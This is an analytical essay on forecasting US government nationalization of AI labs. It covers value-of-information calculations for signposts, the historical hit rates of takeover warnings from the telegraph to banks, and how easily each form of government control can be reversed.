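A signpost provides warning only if outsiders learn about it in time. Suppose officials write a legal opinion 60 days before taking over a lab, and a newspaper obtains it 90 days after it was written. The public then learns of the opinion 30 days after the takeover, so it is a lagging signpost for everyone except the officials. Forecasters should classify a signpost by the date they expect to hear about it, which may be long after it occurs.

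The Fable 5 restriction shows how little warning there can be. The Cairo Review describes intelligence agencies, White House officials, cloud providers and labs improvising a decision process, and much of the detail remains classified or disputed. Someone watching for a new law would have missed it, because officials used existing export controls. The Cairo Review expects government control to expand more often through responses to crises than through legislation. If so, bills are less useful as signposts than the amount of news coverage they get would suggest.

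Public preparations can also disappear quickly. In late May 2026, the administration pulled back its executive order on advanced AI models, then issued a slightly modified version days later. The Commerce Department published a page about labs joining its voluntary testing program and soon took it down. A forecaster who checked once a month could have missed both changes.

AI may also advance faster than the government can prepare. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the energy secretary up to 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent oversight framework. If the bill were enacted on January 1, 2027, the recommendation would be due by December 27 of that year. The Cairo Review warned in June 2026 that AI systems capable of improving themselves might be less than a year away. Officials alarmed by such a system would probably not wait for the recommendation.

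The final decision to nationalize a lab may not be visible, so forecasters can watch for the government's ability to act quickly. Secure facilities, officials with authority to direct a lab, and contracts with emergency powers would all take time to arrange before a crisis, so they could be visible earlier. They would be ambiguous signposts, because a lasting partnership between the government and a lab might need them too.

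### How to calculate the value of a signpost

A forecaster cannot follow every agency, lab and court. One way to choose among signposts is by value of information, which is how much learning a signpost's result would change the forecast, averaged over the possible results. This depends on both how likely the signpost event is and how much it would change the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, developed a version for McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*. Let U be the outcome, such as nationalization, and C the signpost. The formula is:

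value = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability, q, and an old one, p. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The formula calculates a signpost's value from how far the forecast would move if the event happened and how far it would move if it didn't, weighting each distance by the probability of that outcome. If the forecast wouldn't move either way, the value is zero.

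People with different priors cannot easily compare these raw values. Someone who thinks an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance is already nearly certain, so almost nothing they learn will have a high expected value. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide the value by the most that any question could be worth to that person, which is the value of learning the outcome itself:

share of maximum = value ÷ H(U)

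H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

H(U), the entropy of the outcome, measures the forecaster's uncertainty. It is zero when the forecaster is certain and highest when they put the probability at 50%. A signpost with a share of 5% would remove, on average, a twentieth of that uncertainty.

The base of the logarithm changes the raw value but cancels out in the share, which matters when people compare calculators. The code in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) uses base-10 logarithms but labels the result as bits, the unit for base 2.

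Molly also warns against using a signpost that overlaps with the outcome. "The government acquires 60% of OpenAI's votes and keeps them until 2030" would score very well as a signpost for nationalization, but only because it describes nationalization itself.

### Evidence from the conditional-trees study

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions than those already popular online. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. The questions were meant to help forecast whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

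Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked the participant for the probability of the final outcome, then for events that were at least 10% likely by some earlier date and would raise that probability a lot. The participant chose the best event, added detail and estimated the probability of the outcome if that event happened. The interviewer usually repeated this for two later dates, which produced a chain of increasingly serious warnings called a conditional tree. Participants could win $1,000 if one of their ideas led to a highly informative question.

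A separate team turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions with explicit rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters rated the questions, first taking no more than a minute on each, then spending longer on the selected questions for which the researchers calculated the value of information. For comparison, seven of them also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites. Almost all of the site questions the researchers collected came from Metaculus and Manifold, which also host many of the public questions about nationalization.

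Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10).

The best question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. The superforecasters expected its answer to remove only about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. The figure for the best popular question was 0.28%. Popular questions are often about events that matter in themselves, so they weren't written to help predict something else.

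The study measured how much people expected to change their minds, not whether the change would make them more accurate. The first important questions won't resolve until 2030. The sample was tiny, and the superforecasters were skeptical of extinction risk while the experts were mostly worried about it. The two groups also disagreed about what would be informative. The experts gave the absence of any demonstrably safe human-level AI by 2070 nearly 15% of the maximum value, while the superforecasters gave it less than 0.4%.

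A reader of a summary post asked why experts thought a smaller AI disaster would make extinction more likely, when it might also frighten people into taking precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question and cautioned against relying on any one number.

Some participants also gave inconsistent probabilities, which is an easy mistake to make about AI labs too. Suppose a forecaster gives nationalization a 10% chance, a rule requiring clearances for all lab staff a 50% chance, and nationalization a 30% chance if the rule passes. The last two figures imply a 15% chance of both the rule and nationalization, which is more than the 10% given to nationalization overall. Molly treats such a mismatch as a sign that thinking about the event has changed the person's mind. That may be true, but the forecaster should settle on a new prior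 before scoring the signpost. Otherwise, the score will include a change of mind that happened before the event.

The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking for fewer questions or using language models to write them. In a small 2023 contest described by Molly, participants rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative on average than their own. A forecaster of nationalization could use a current model to propose signposts and spend the interviews on estimating their probabilities.

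The institute also measures whether a question would reduce disagreement between two people. This is useful because a signpost can inform both people and still widen the gap between their forecasts. For example, observing a signpost with a likelihood ratio of 3 nearly doubles the gap between forecasters who start at 4% and 25%. To settle an argument, they should look for an event whose likelihood ratio they disagree about.

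### A common event against a rare one

A simpler measure of a signpost's value is the expected squared change in probability. It equals the improvement a forecaster should expect in their Brier score from learning the signpost's result. The example below assumes a 10% prior and compares two invented signposts with end-of-2027 deadlines. One is a statute that authorizes the president to take over a leading lab. The other is an announcement by a leading lab that it is developing a model for the government in a classified facility.

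| | Takeover statute | Classified development |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 0.5% | 40% |
| Forecast of nationalization if it does | 90% | 18% |
| Forecast if it does not | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Expected squared change | 0.0032 | 0.0043 |
| Share of maximum, squared measure | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Share of maximum, McCaslin and colleagues' measure | 2.7% | 7.2% |

For the statute, the calculation is 0.005 × 0.80² + 0.995 × 0.004², or about 0.0032. Nearly all of that comes from the small chance that the statute passes. For classified development, it is 0.40 × 0.08² + 0.60 × 0.053², or about 0.0043. About two-fifths of that comes from the chance that the announcement never comes.

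The forecaster should expect to learn more from watching for classified development than for the statute, even though the statute is 81 times as likely under nationalization as otherwise and classified development is only about twice as likely. The advantage is larger with the measure from McCaslin and colleagues, which gives more weight to changes in probabilities close to zero, such as the fall from 10% to 4.7%.

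The same calculation ranks the illustrative signposts from the earlier table of 2026 events. The scores below cover only what an event would reveal about nationalization, not about the choice between partnership and an arm's-length relation.

| Signpost | Chance | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if not | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal stake carries votes or a veto | 13% | 34% | 6% | 0.0089 |
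| Officials order a research pause and direct the remaining work | 7% | 45% | 7% | 0.0088 |
| Every new model needs federal permission | 22% | 23% | 6% | 0.0045 |
| A law compels early access | 35% | 17% | 6% | 0.0028 |
| Government acquires any minority stake | 39% | 15% | 7% | 0.0019 |
| An order invites early access | 63% | 11% | 8% | 0.0002 |

Federal direction of research would change the forecast more than a voting stake would, but a voting stake is about twice as likely, so the two are almost equally worth watching. The invitation to share models early is the least useful signpost, even though it is the most likely event on the list. The difference in value between the top two is far smaller than the error in the guesses behind them, but the difference between the top and bottom of the list should remain under any reasonable change to the numbers.

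Secrecy can greatly reduce a signpost's value. Suppose government lawyers write a takeover opinion in 80% of the futures that lead to nationalization and in 10% of the others. If the opinion were always public, it would score 0.028, more than three times the highest score in the table. If outsiders learn of only one opinion in ten before the takeover, the score falls to 0.0024. A leaked opinion would still raise the forecast to 47%, but a leak is too unlikely to justify spending most of one's time watching for it.

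### When to watch the rare signpost anyway

Rare signposts often take little effort to watch. Congress publishes its bills, so a forecaster could watch for a statute by setting an automatic alert for a few phrases. Watching for classified development may require reading contracts, job advertisements and company statements for months. If two signposts have similar scores, the one that takes less time to watch is the better choice.

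Forecasters can also combine rare signposts into one. A takeover might start with a statute, an emergency order, a court ruling or a contract that a lab signs under pressure. If each has a 0.5% chance and would raise the forecast to 90%, and at most one can happen by the deadline, a signpost that counts any of the four has a 2% chance and a score of 0.013, about three times that of classified development.

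The strongest reason to watch a rare event is that it could change a decision. Suppose a foreign ministry runs important software on an American lab's model. Switching to another supplier would cost $20 million, while a takeover would cost the ministry $40 million if it hadn't switched. Switching is worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is above 50%. An announcement of classified development would raise the ministry's forecast from 10% to 18%, but the ministry would still keep its supplier, so watching for the announcement wouldn't help with this decision.

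The statute would raise the forecast to 90% and the expected loss to $36 million. By switching for $20 million, the ministry would save $16 million on average. The statute has a 0.5% chance of passing, so watching for it is worth at most $80,000 today. This assumes that the ministry has time to switch. If switching takes a year and the president could use the statute within a week, the ministry would do better to watch for the bill's first committee vote, even though that would be weaker evidence.

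## How often past warnings of takeover were false alarms

A ministry that changed its AI supplier after every warning of a takeover would waste a lot of money if most of the warnings were false alarms. Americans have heard warnings of takeovers of telegraph lines, railroads, steel mills and banks for more than 150 years. The share that came true could be from 6% to 70%, depending on the rules for counting, so a forecaster should choose the rules before looking at the cases.

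### A rule for counting

Every case belongs in one of four cells.

| | Takeover follows | No takeover follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

The hit rate is the share of warnings that were followed by a takeover, and the rest are false alarms. Without fixed rules for how long to wait and what counts as a takeover, anyone can raise the rate by waiting longer or lower it by excluding brief seizures.

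For this count, a serious warning is a public proposal, order or law that would put a particular American company or industry under federal control. It must come from the president, a cabinet member, Congress, the chair of a congressional committee, or an outsider whose call drew national attention. Repeated calls in one campaign count as one warning. A proposal for a new public competitor doesn't count, because it would leave the private companies independent.

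The waiting period is five years from the first warning in the campaign, which is about two years longer than the time left before the working definitions for AI labs expire.

As in the working definition of nationalization, a takeover means that the government holds at least half the votes in a company or has the final say, in this case over its operations. During the First World War, the gunmaker Smith & Wesson remained a private company on paper, but the government limited its profit to one dollar and made practically all its operating decisions, according to Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. Government control can also be nominal. When President Franklin Roosevelt seized the railroads in December 1943 to prevent a strike, he made their presidents colonels, put them in charge of the regions, and gave the lines back after 19 days. The count therefore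 uses two standards, a narrow one that requires at least two years of control and a broad one that includes takeovers of any length.

### Ten warnings

Most of the cases below come from Hanna and from Janson and Yoo's *The Wires Go to War* (2013), a study of the telephone takeover. The list is incomplete and probably leaves out more false alarms than hits. Hanna, who is sympathetic to public ownership, set out to describe takeovers and had little reason to look for proposals that failed.

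| Industry | Warning | What followed within five years | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1866: Congress gives the government an option to buy every line | No purchase | False alarm | False alarm |
| Telephone and telegraph | 1913: The postmaster general proposes public ownership | One year of federal control from July 1918 | False alarm | Hit |
| Railroads | 1916: Congress authorizes wartime control | Federal control from December 1917 to March 1920 | Hit | Hit |
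| Radio | 1916: A committee chairman's bill would give the Navy control | More than two years of Navy control from April 1917 | Hit | Hit |
| Private power in Tennessee | 1933: A new federal authority can take private dams | No purchase until 1939 | False alarm | False alarm |
| Steel | 1952: President Truman orders a seizure | Eight weeks of federal control | False alarm | Hit |
| Defense contractors | 1969: The economist John Kenneth Galbraith calls for nationalization | No takeover | False alarm | False alarm |
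| Passenger railroads | 1970: Congress creates Amtrak to run passenger trains | Amtrak takes over most services in 1971 | Hit | Hit |
| Northeastern freight railroads | 1974: Congress creates Conrail to acquire bankrupt lines | Conrail begins operating in 1976 | Hit | Hit |
| Large banks | 2009: Economists debate nationalization | No takeover of the largest banks | False alarm | False alarm |

Whether the telephone case counts as a false alarm depends on the starting date. In 1912, Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock proposed making the telegraph part of the postal system, but President Taft disavowed the idea when he sent Hitchcock's report to Congress. In its annual report for 1911, AT&T had called government ownership "not likely to become anything more than academic", though it spent four pages arguing against it. In December 1913, the next postmaster general, Albert Burleson, proposed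 public ownership of telephones as well. The government took over both industries in July 1918, four years and eight months later. Burleson's proposal therefore counts as a hit, while Hitchcock's, made about six years before the takeover, counts as a false alarm.

Truman seized the steel mills on April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. The companies sued at once, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3 on June 2. Two justices in the majority held that only Congress could authorize the seizure of private property. The other four thought a president might sometimes act alone, but that this emergency was not severe enough.

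Galbraith made his argument in the *New York Times*, under a headline saying that the big defense firms "are really public firms". Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* reported that he wanted the government to use US bonds to buy out the shareholders of any company that depended heavily enough on government business. Time saw some logic in this, because steady employment would keep skilled teams together in slack years, but thought that few Americans wanted the government to take over private corporations. Charlie Cray and Lee Drutman revived the idea in a law journal in 2005, according to Stanton's *Why It's Time to Nationalize the US Defense Industry*, but the contractors are still private.

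The banks are harder to classify. Elliott's *Bank Nationalization*, published by the Brookings Institution in February 2009, treated widespread nationalization as a serious option, and in *William K. Tabb on The Road Not Traveled*, Tabb calls the decision not to nationalize "the road not traveled". Yet on the history site Bunk, Hanna includes "banks" in a list of American nationalizations in the 2000s. The government bought shares in the largest banks but never took a majority stake, so the warning was a false alarm under the working definition.

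Several well-known episodes are missing from the table because they don't fit its rule. There was no private atomic industry to take over in 1946, when the Atomic Energy Act gave a civilian commission the plants built by the wartime bomb project. Senators in the 1970s proposed a federal oil company, and a White House memo leaked in 2018 proposed a government-built 5G network. Both would have added a public enterprise and left the existing companies in private hands. In 2025, during a quarrel between President Trump and Elon Musk, the political strategist Steve Bannon called for the government to seize Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. That warning can't be counted as a false alarm until its waiting period ends in 2030.

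The takeovers of 2001 and 2008–09 could count as either hits or misses, because public warnings came only months or weeks ahead, or days in the case of the insurer AIG. After the September 11 attacks, a federal agency replaced the private contractors who screened airline passengers. In September 2008 the government took control of AIG and of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in 2009 it became the majority owner of General Motors.

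### How far the answer moves

The usual formula for estimating a rate from a small sample is (hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2). It adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary false alarm to the record, so the estimate can never be 0% or 100%. Under the narrow rule, 4 of the 10 cases are hits, so the estimate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%. Under the broad rule, 6 are hits, so the estimate is 7 ÷ 12, or 58%.

Small changes to the list move these figures a long way.

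| Change to the count | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 58% |
| Leave out the outsiders' calls (defense contractors and banks) | 50% | 70% |
| Leave out the laws that created Amtrak and Conrail | 30% | 50% |
| Wait ten years instead of five | 50% | 67% |
| Add the takeovers of 2001 and 2008–09 as four hits | 56% | 69% |
| Add the 1970s oil proposals and the 5G memo as false alarms | 36% | 50% |
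| Count 16 favorable committee reports on the telegraph separately | 19% | 26% |
| Count 70 telegraph bills separately | 6% | 9% |

The last two rows matter most. Members of Congress introduced more than seventy bills for a government telegraph between 1866 and 1890, according to Hochfelder's *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (2002). Some of these bills would have set up a competitor to Western Union, the dominant company, instead of buying it. According to a government report cited by Janson and Yoo, committees endorsed the idea sixteen times. Counting each bill as a separate alarm would give more than seventy alarms about a single question.

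Counting by campaign is better for a forecaster because most of the bills repeated a familiar argument. By the same rule, the Hawley–Blumenthal and Blackburn texts on AI count as one campaign.

The rows for Amtrak and Conrail create a bias in the other direction, because a takeover was nearly certain by the time Congress had created a public company to run the trains. Leaving out such late warnings lowers the hit rate under the narrow rule to 30%. Even that may be too high, because the formula gives 50% when there are no cases, which is far too high for an event as rare as nationalization. A forecaster who, before seeing any cases, expected about one warning in ten to come true could use (hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 10) instead, which gives 25% under the narrow rule and 35% under the broad one.

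The Second World War should be counted separately because the government seized so many plants that they would dominate the total. Hanna quotes John Ohly, who wrote a government study of the seizures. According to Ohly, the government took over about one plant a week in the three months before Japan's defeat, and in about twenty other situations it stopped only at the last minute or because the war ended. If both figures cover the same three months, there were roughly 13 seizures and 20 near misses, so about 40% of the warnings were followed by a seizure. But the warnings concerned individual plants during a world war, and most of the seizures were short.

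### What the hits had in common

All six hits under the broad rule involved a war or an industry in financial trouble, and the railroads of 1917 involved both. Two of the four false alarms also met one of these conditions, since Galbraith wrote during the Vietnam War and the bank debate followed a financial crash. The small-sample formula gives 7 ÷ 8 for the hits and 3 ÷ 6 for the false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. The ratio is 1.9 for war alone and 1.5 for financial trouble alone. These ratios depend heavily on single cases. If one of the peacetime false alarms had come in wartime, the ratio for war would fall to 1.25.

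War probably mattered partly because it came with legal powers. A 1912 law allowed the president to take control of radio stations in wartime, and Wilson used it on the day the Senate ratified the declaration of war on Germany. Congress had authorized control of the railroads in 1916, and it passed a resolution on telephones and telegraphs days before Wilson took them over. Truman had neither a declaration of war nor a law that clearly allowed him to seize the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him even though the Defense Production Act of 1950 was in force. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a new statute on AI than to a presidential declaration of emergency.

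A statute isn't enough by itself to predict a takeover, though. Congress gave the government five years to buy the telegraph lines at a price set by arbitrators, but the government let the option expire.

The owners' attitude seems to matter too. The railroads accepted federal control because the government promised them their average operating income from three profitable years. The telephone companies also expected to benefit from their takeover, while the steel companies fought theirs in court and won. High cost can still prevent the government from keeping what it has taken. The Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* gives an estimate of about $1.2 billion for the Bell telephone system's physical property, and describes the expense of buying the wires as the main obstacle, in the public's mind, to keeping them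 permanently. OpenAI's offer of shares would spare the government this expense, but only for a small stake.

In wartime, officials also seized companies that refused to supply them or to obey their rulings. Hanna describes two arms suppliers in the First World War, Liberty Ordnance and Mosler Safe, that could not or would not produce war materials at a reasonable price. The government took over both and hired other private companies to run them. In 1944 soldiers removed the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a department store chain, from his office because he had defied the government's labor board. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was also about a supplier's refusal, but no world war was under way, and the dispute ended in a penalty other than seizure.

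Most of the US government's seizures of businesses during the Second World War were a response to strikes and other labor disputes. Roosevelt took over about 3,300 coal mines in May 1943 because some 500,000 miners had stopped work. A president is unlikely to have this reason for taking over an AI lab.

Foreign ownership made long seizures more likely. The Navy refused to return radio to its previous owners because it believed British interests controlled the largest of them, the American Marconi Company. During the Second World War, the government took control of 17 subsidiaries of foreign companies and held a majority of the shares in all but two. It kept them for a median of seven years. America's leading AI labs have American owners, so this history is a reason to expect any seizure of them to be shorter.

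Financial trouble has led to rescues as often as to takeovers. In 1971 the government gave the aircraft maker Lockheed nearly $250 million in loan guarantees and left it private. In 1980 it gave the carmaker Chrysler $1.2 billion in guarantees. In exchange, a federal board could inspect all of Chrysler's records, and the company needed the board's approval for any sale of assets above $5 million and any labor contract above $10 million. Under the working definitions for AI labs, terms like these would probably count as partnership. In 1984 the government tried a $2 billion assistance package for Continental Illinois, the country's seventh-largest bank. When that failed, it took 80% of the shares and replaced the top managers and the board.

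Every case in this table had a private industry, so we can't use it to test whether the absence of one matters. It might matter because, in the case of atomic energy in 1946, there were no shareholders to compensate, no customers to reassure and no company to sue. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) similarly describes the Manhattan Project as a new government program, not the takeover of an existing company. Atomic energy is therefore a weak precedent for taking over the existing AI labs.

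Radio is a closer match. It was a young technology in 1917, only eleven years after the first broadcast, and the Navy had wanted to control it before the war. Once in charge, the Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations, closed the rest and shut down every amateur operator. It also helped settle a patent deadlock by protecting manufacturers from lawsuits. The admirals wanted to keep radio permanently, but Congress refused. By then the Navy had alienated the industry and was competing with the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department for control.

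### The noise-to-signal ratio

A hit rate uses only two of the four cells, the hits and the false alarms. To judge how informative a warning is, forecasters also need to know how often takeovers happen without a warning and how often there is neither a warning nor a takeover.

Economists who study currency crises have a standard way to use all four. Reinhart, Kaminsky and Lizondo (1998), in *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, proposed watching monthly figures such as exports, stock prices and foreign reserves. When a figure crosses a set threshold, it signals that a crisis may come within 24 months. For each figure, the method compares how often the signal appears when no crisis is coming with how often it appears when one is:

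noise-to-signal ratio = [false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)] ÷ [hits ÷ (hits + misses)]

The threshold is the value that minimizes the noise-to-signal ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the signal is equally common in both situations and has no predictive value. The ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio, so a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 is a likelihood ratio of 4.

Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested whether the method would have warned investors of the 1997 Asian crisis. They defined a crisis as a combined fall in a country's currency and reserves that was more than three standard deviations above that country's average. Using data from 23 countries up to April 1995, they set a threshold for each indicator and combined the signals into a probability of crisis. They then applied the result to later months, counting any estimate above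 25% as an alarm.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 31 | 52 | 83 |
| **No alarm** | 91 | 286 | 377 |
| **Total** | 122 | 338 | 460 |

Of the 83 alarms, 52 (63%) were false. But a crisis followed 37% of the alarms and only 24% of the months without an alarm, so the alarms had some predictive value. Alarms occurred in 52 of the 338 months that were not followed by a crisis and in 31 of the 122 that were, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of about 0.6 and a likelihood ratio of 1.65. Before the test, the best single indicator, an overvalued currency, had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25 on the data used to set its threshold. Berg and Pattillo warn that a search through many possible indicators can easily find some that fit past crises by chance.

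Making an alarm stricter can make it less useful. When Berg and Pattillo required an estimated probability of a crisis above 50%, five of the six alarms were right, and the noise-to-signal ratio fell to about 0.07. But those alarms caught only 5 of the 122 months that preceded a crisis. As a signpost for nationalization, a signed seizure order has the same weakness, because it would be absent for most of the months before a takeover.

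To calculate the ratio for takeovers, a researcher would have to list every major industry, including those that nobody proposed to nationalize, and check each one over the same periods. Suppose the list had 1,000 cases, each covering one industry for five years. Suppose also that takeovers happened in 10 cases, warnings preceded 6 of those takeovers, and there were 44 false alarms.

In this invented example, 88% of the warnings are false alarms. A warning appears in 60% of the cases that end in takeover and in 4.4% of the others, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.07 and a likelihood ratio of about 13.5. A warning is still worth taking into account, because it raises the chance of a takeover from 1% to 12%.

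Applying the 13.5 ratio to AI would also be a mistake. The ratio compares industries that people talk about nationalizing with industries that nobody mentions, and the starting estimate of 10% to 15% for AI labs already assumes that governments care about the industry. Multiplying the odds by 13.5 would raise a 10% forecast to 60%, mostly by counting the same talk twice. Once an industry has had one serious warning, the useful comparison is between industries with one warning and industries with several, and the telegraph bills suggest that the second warning adds much less than the first.

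A real calculation would also need far more takeovers. Berg and Pattillo had as many as 70 crises from which to set a threshold. The ten American warnings, six of them hits, are too few to set a threshold and then test it on separate cases.

### Oil nationalizations across countries

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, covers takeovers of foreign-owned oil companies around the world. In their summary of an earlier version for the economics site VoxEU, they count 73 takeovers between 1960 and 2002. Most came in the 1970s, when oil prices were very high. Takeovers almost disappeared as prices fell over the next two decades, then returned when prices rose again.

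It isn't obvious why a government would seize companies when prices rise, since it could tax them more and keep the benefit of their skills. Guriev and colleagues point out that no outside court can make a government honor such an agreement. A company is safe only as long as the government expects to gain more from its future production than from taking its assets now. For example, suppose seizing an oil field would bring a government an extra $15 billion immediately but lose it $20 billion in future revenue. The government does better to leave the field alone. If a jump in the oil price raises the immediate gain to $30 billion, the government does better to seize the field, even though it will be less productive afterwards.

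Their data fit this explanation. Takeovers were more likely when oil prices were above their long-run trend and when governments faced fewer checks on their power. A given country was also more likely to seize oil companies when its own government faced fewer checks. This is better evidence than a comparison between, say, Venezuela and Norway, which differ in many other ways.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities resembles a jump in the oil price because it makes the asset a government could seize today more valuable. But a government may have two reasons for restraint with AI that it doesn't have with oil. First, a lab's researchers can quit, whereas oil stays in the ground after its owners leave. Second, if officials expect next year's models to be far better than this year's, they could lose more by disrupting the lab than they gain by seizing what it has now. The second reason would weaken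 if AI could do most of the research, since the government would then need fewer researchers.

The study can't provide a false-alarm rate because it records takeovers but not threats that were never carried out. All the companies in it were foreign-owned, so the governments that seized them avoided a political obstacle that an American president would face. Its most useful lesson for the United States is to watch the checks on presidential power, such as whether courts can still stop a seizure as quickly as they stopped Truman's.

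### Whether to discount alarms about AI

The case for discounting alarms about AI is that people have called for public control of one new technology after another, most of those calls failed, and today's will probably fail too. Thierer makes the first of these points in a piece for the R Street Institute, writing that every major technological revolution eventually brings such calls and that "the argument is always the same". He is right about the telegraph. In 1844 the politician Henry Clay warned that its private owners could "monopolize intelligence" and wanted the government to have exclusive control.

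The failure rate of such calls is less clear because the record is selective. Congress keeps its bills, so historians can count seventy proposals about the telegraph, but an official's private threat to a company may leave no trace. People also forget takeovers. Janson and Yoo list many histories of the telephone industry that don't mention the year of government control, and Hanna thinks that most people underestimate the number of seizures in the Second World War. Missing takeovers make the hit rate look too low, but missing threats probably inflate it by more, because threats leave fewer records than takeovers do. The true rate is therefore probably below the 42% in the table.

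Some warnings also fail because people act on them. Berg and Pattillo note that officials who see signs of a currency crisis may act to prevent it, and that a good warning system could stop working once everyone knows about it. Several of Ohly's near misses presumably ended because the companies or unions gave way. After the Supreme Court's ruling on steel, Truman began considering a second seizure under another law. That threat, his personal involvement, and the damage from a seven-week strike led to a settlement that gave the workers roughly what his wage board had recommended.

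A forecaster should still count an averted takeover as a false alarm, because the forecast is about whether the takeover happens. But the warning may have been a good signpost for a different outcome, such as partnership. If an AI lab responds to a threat of seizure by giving officials a binding say over its releases, the forecaster should record that the threat was followed by partnership as well as that it was a false alarm for nationalization. A forecaster who recorded only the false alarm would learn to ignore threats that changed the lab's relationship with the government.

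The strongest objection to using this history is that AI is fundamentally different from the industries in it. Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction, and the government has never left nuclear weapons in private hands. If the comparison is right, we can learn little from a century of telephone and railroad history. Otherwise, AI is another valuable industry with some military uses, and nationalizing it would face the usual obstacles.

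A forecaster can give some weight to both views. Suppose the chance of nationalization is 60% if officials treat AI like nuclear weapons and 5% if they treat it like earlier industries. Giving the nuclear comparison a 10% chance produces a forecast of 10.5%, and giving it 30% produces 21.5%. Most of the disagreement about AI alarms is therefore about how much weight to give that comparison, and evidence about how officials see AI is more relevant to that question than another count of failed bills. A law that banned private companies from training the most capable models would be strong evidence for the nuclear comparison.

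Few of the alarms of 2026 would pass the test for a serious warning. Trump's talk of minority stakes fails it, as do the Pentagon's threat to compel a supplier and the two Senate texts on nationalization, which proposed only a study. Ackerman's call for a public takeover passes, and so does Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50% public stake in the big AI companies, if the shares carry votes. Both resemble the earlier calls to take over defense contractors and banks, neither of which led to a takeover. Two cases are too few to justify giving such calls a likelihood ratio below 1, but they give no reason to set it much above 1.

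An official proposal to take control of a named lab would deserve more weight. A likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3 seems reasonable for the first such proposal, which would raise a 10% forecast to between 14% and 25%. The low end is close to the 1.65 found for currency alarms, which had much better data, and the high end allows for the better record of warnings from presidents and Congress. Later repetitions by the same people should get a ratio close to 1 unless they add a statute, a budget or a deadline.

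## Reversals after a change of administration

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Suppose a forecaster had predicted in early 2023 that the government would require such reports by the end of 2025. The prediction was right if it meant the government would adopt the requirement at some point before then, but wrong if it meant the requirement would be in force on that date.

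### "Ever" and "in force"

Many public questions about nationalization resolve on whether something ever happens. Kalshi's contract on federal stakes, for example, pays out even if the government later sells its shares. The working definitions instead depend on what is in force on January 1, 2030, almost a year after the next president takes office.

The two forecasts can be far apart. Suppose the current administration has a 30% chance of adopting a rule before January 2029 that requires labs to get federal permission to release their most capable models. If it does, the next administration has a 40% chance of undoing the rule. If it doesn't, the next administration has a 10% chance of adopting one before 2030.

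Out of 1,000 futures, the current administration adopts the rule in 300. The next administration reverses it in 120 of those and keeps it in 180. In 70 of the other 700, the next administration adopts a rule of its own. The rule therefore exists at some point in 370 futures (37%) but is in force in 2030 in only 250 (25%). The 120 reversals account for the 12-point gap.

With *a* for the chance of adoption, *r* for the chance of reversal and *n* for the chance that the next administration starts afresh, the formulas are:

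ever = a + (1 − a) × n

in force = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × n

The same signpost can move the two forecasts by different amounts. Suppose a leaked draft of the rule raises the chance of adoption from 30% to 60%. The forecast for "ever" rises from 37% to 64%, while the forecast for "in force" rises only from 25% to 40%. If the next administration were 90% likely to undo the rule, the leak would not change the "in force" forecast, because the rule would have a 10% chance of being in force in 2030 whether or not the current administration had adopted it.

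### How hard each instrument is to undo

The chance of reversal depends heavily on the instrument. The table ranks seven instruments from easiest to hardest to undo. The percentages are illustrative guesses at the chance that a new president who dislikes the control removes it within a year.

| Instrument | What the new president has to do | Case | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Stop repeating it | The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic in February 2026, then chose another penalty | 90% |
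| Contract | Cancel it or let it expire | Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products the same month | 65% |
| Executive order | Sign another order | Order 14110 lasted 15 months | 55% |
| Agency rule | Stop enforcing it, then withdraw it | The AI Diffusion Rule lasted four months | 40% |
| Statute | Persuade Congress to change it | Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after eight years | 15% |
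| Large equity stake | Find buyers and agree on a price | The government took four years to sell its General Motors shares | 10% |
| Absorbed staff and facilities | Rebuild a private company | The nuclear weapons laboratories are still federal property | 5% |

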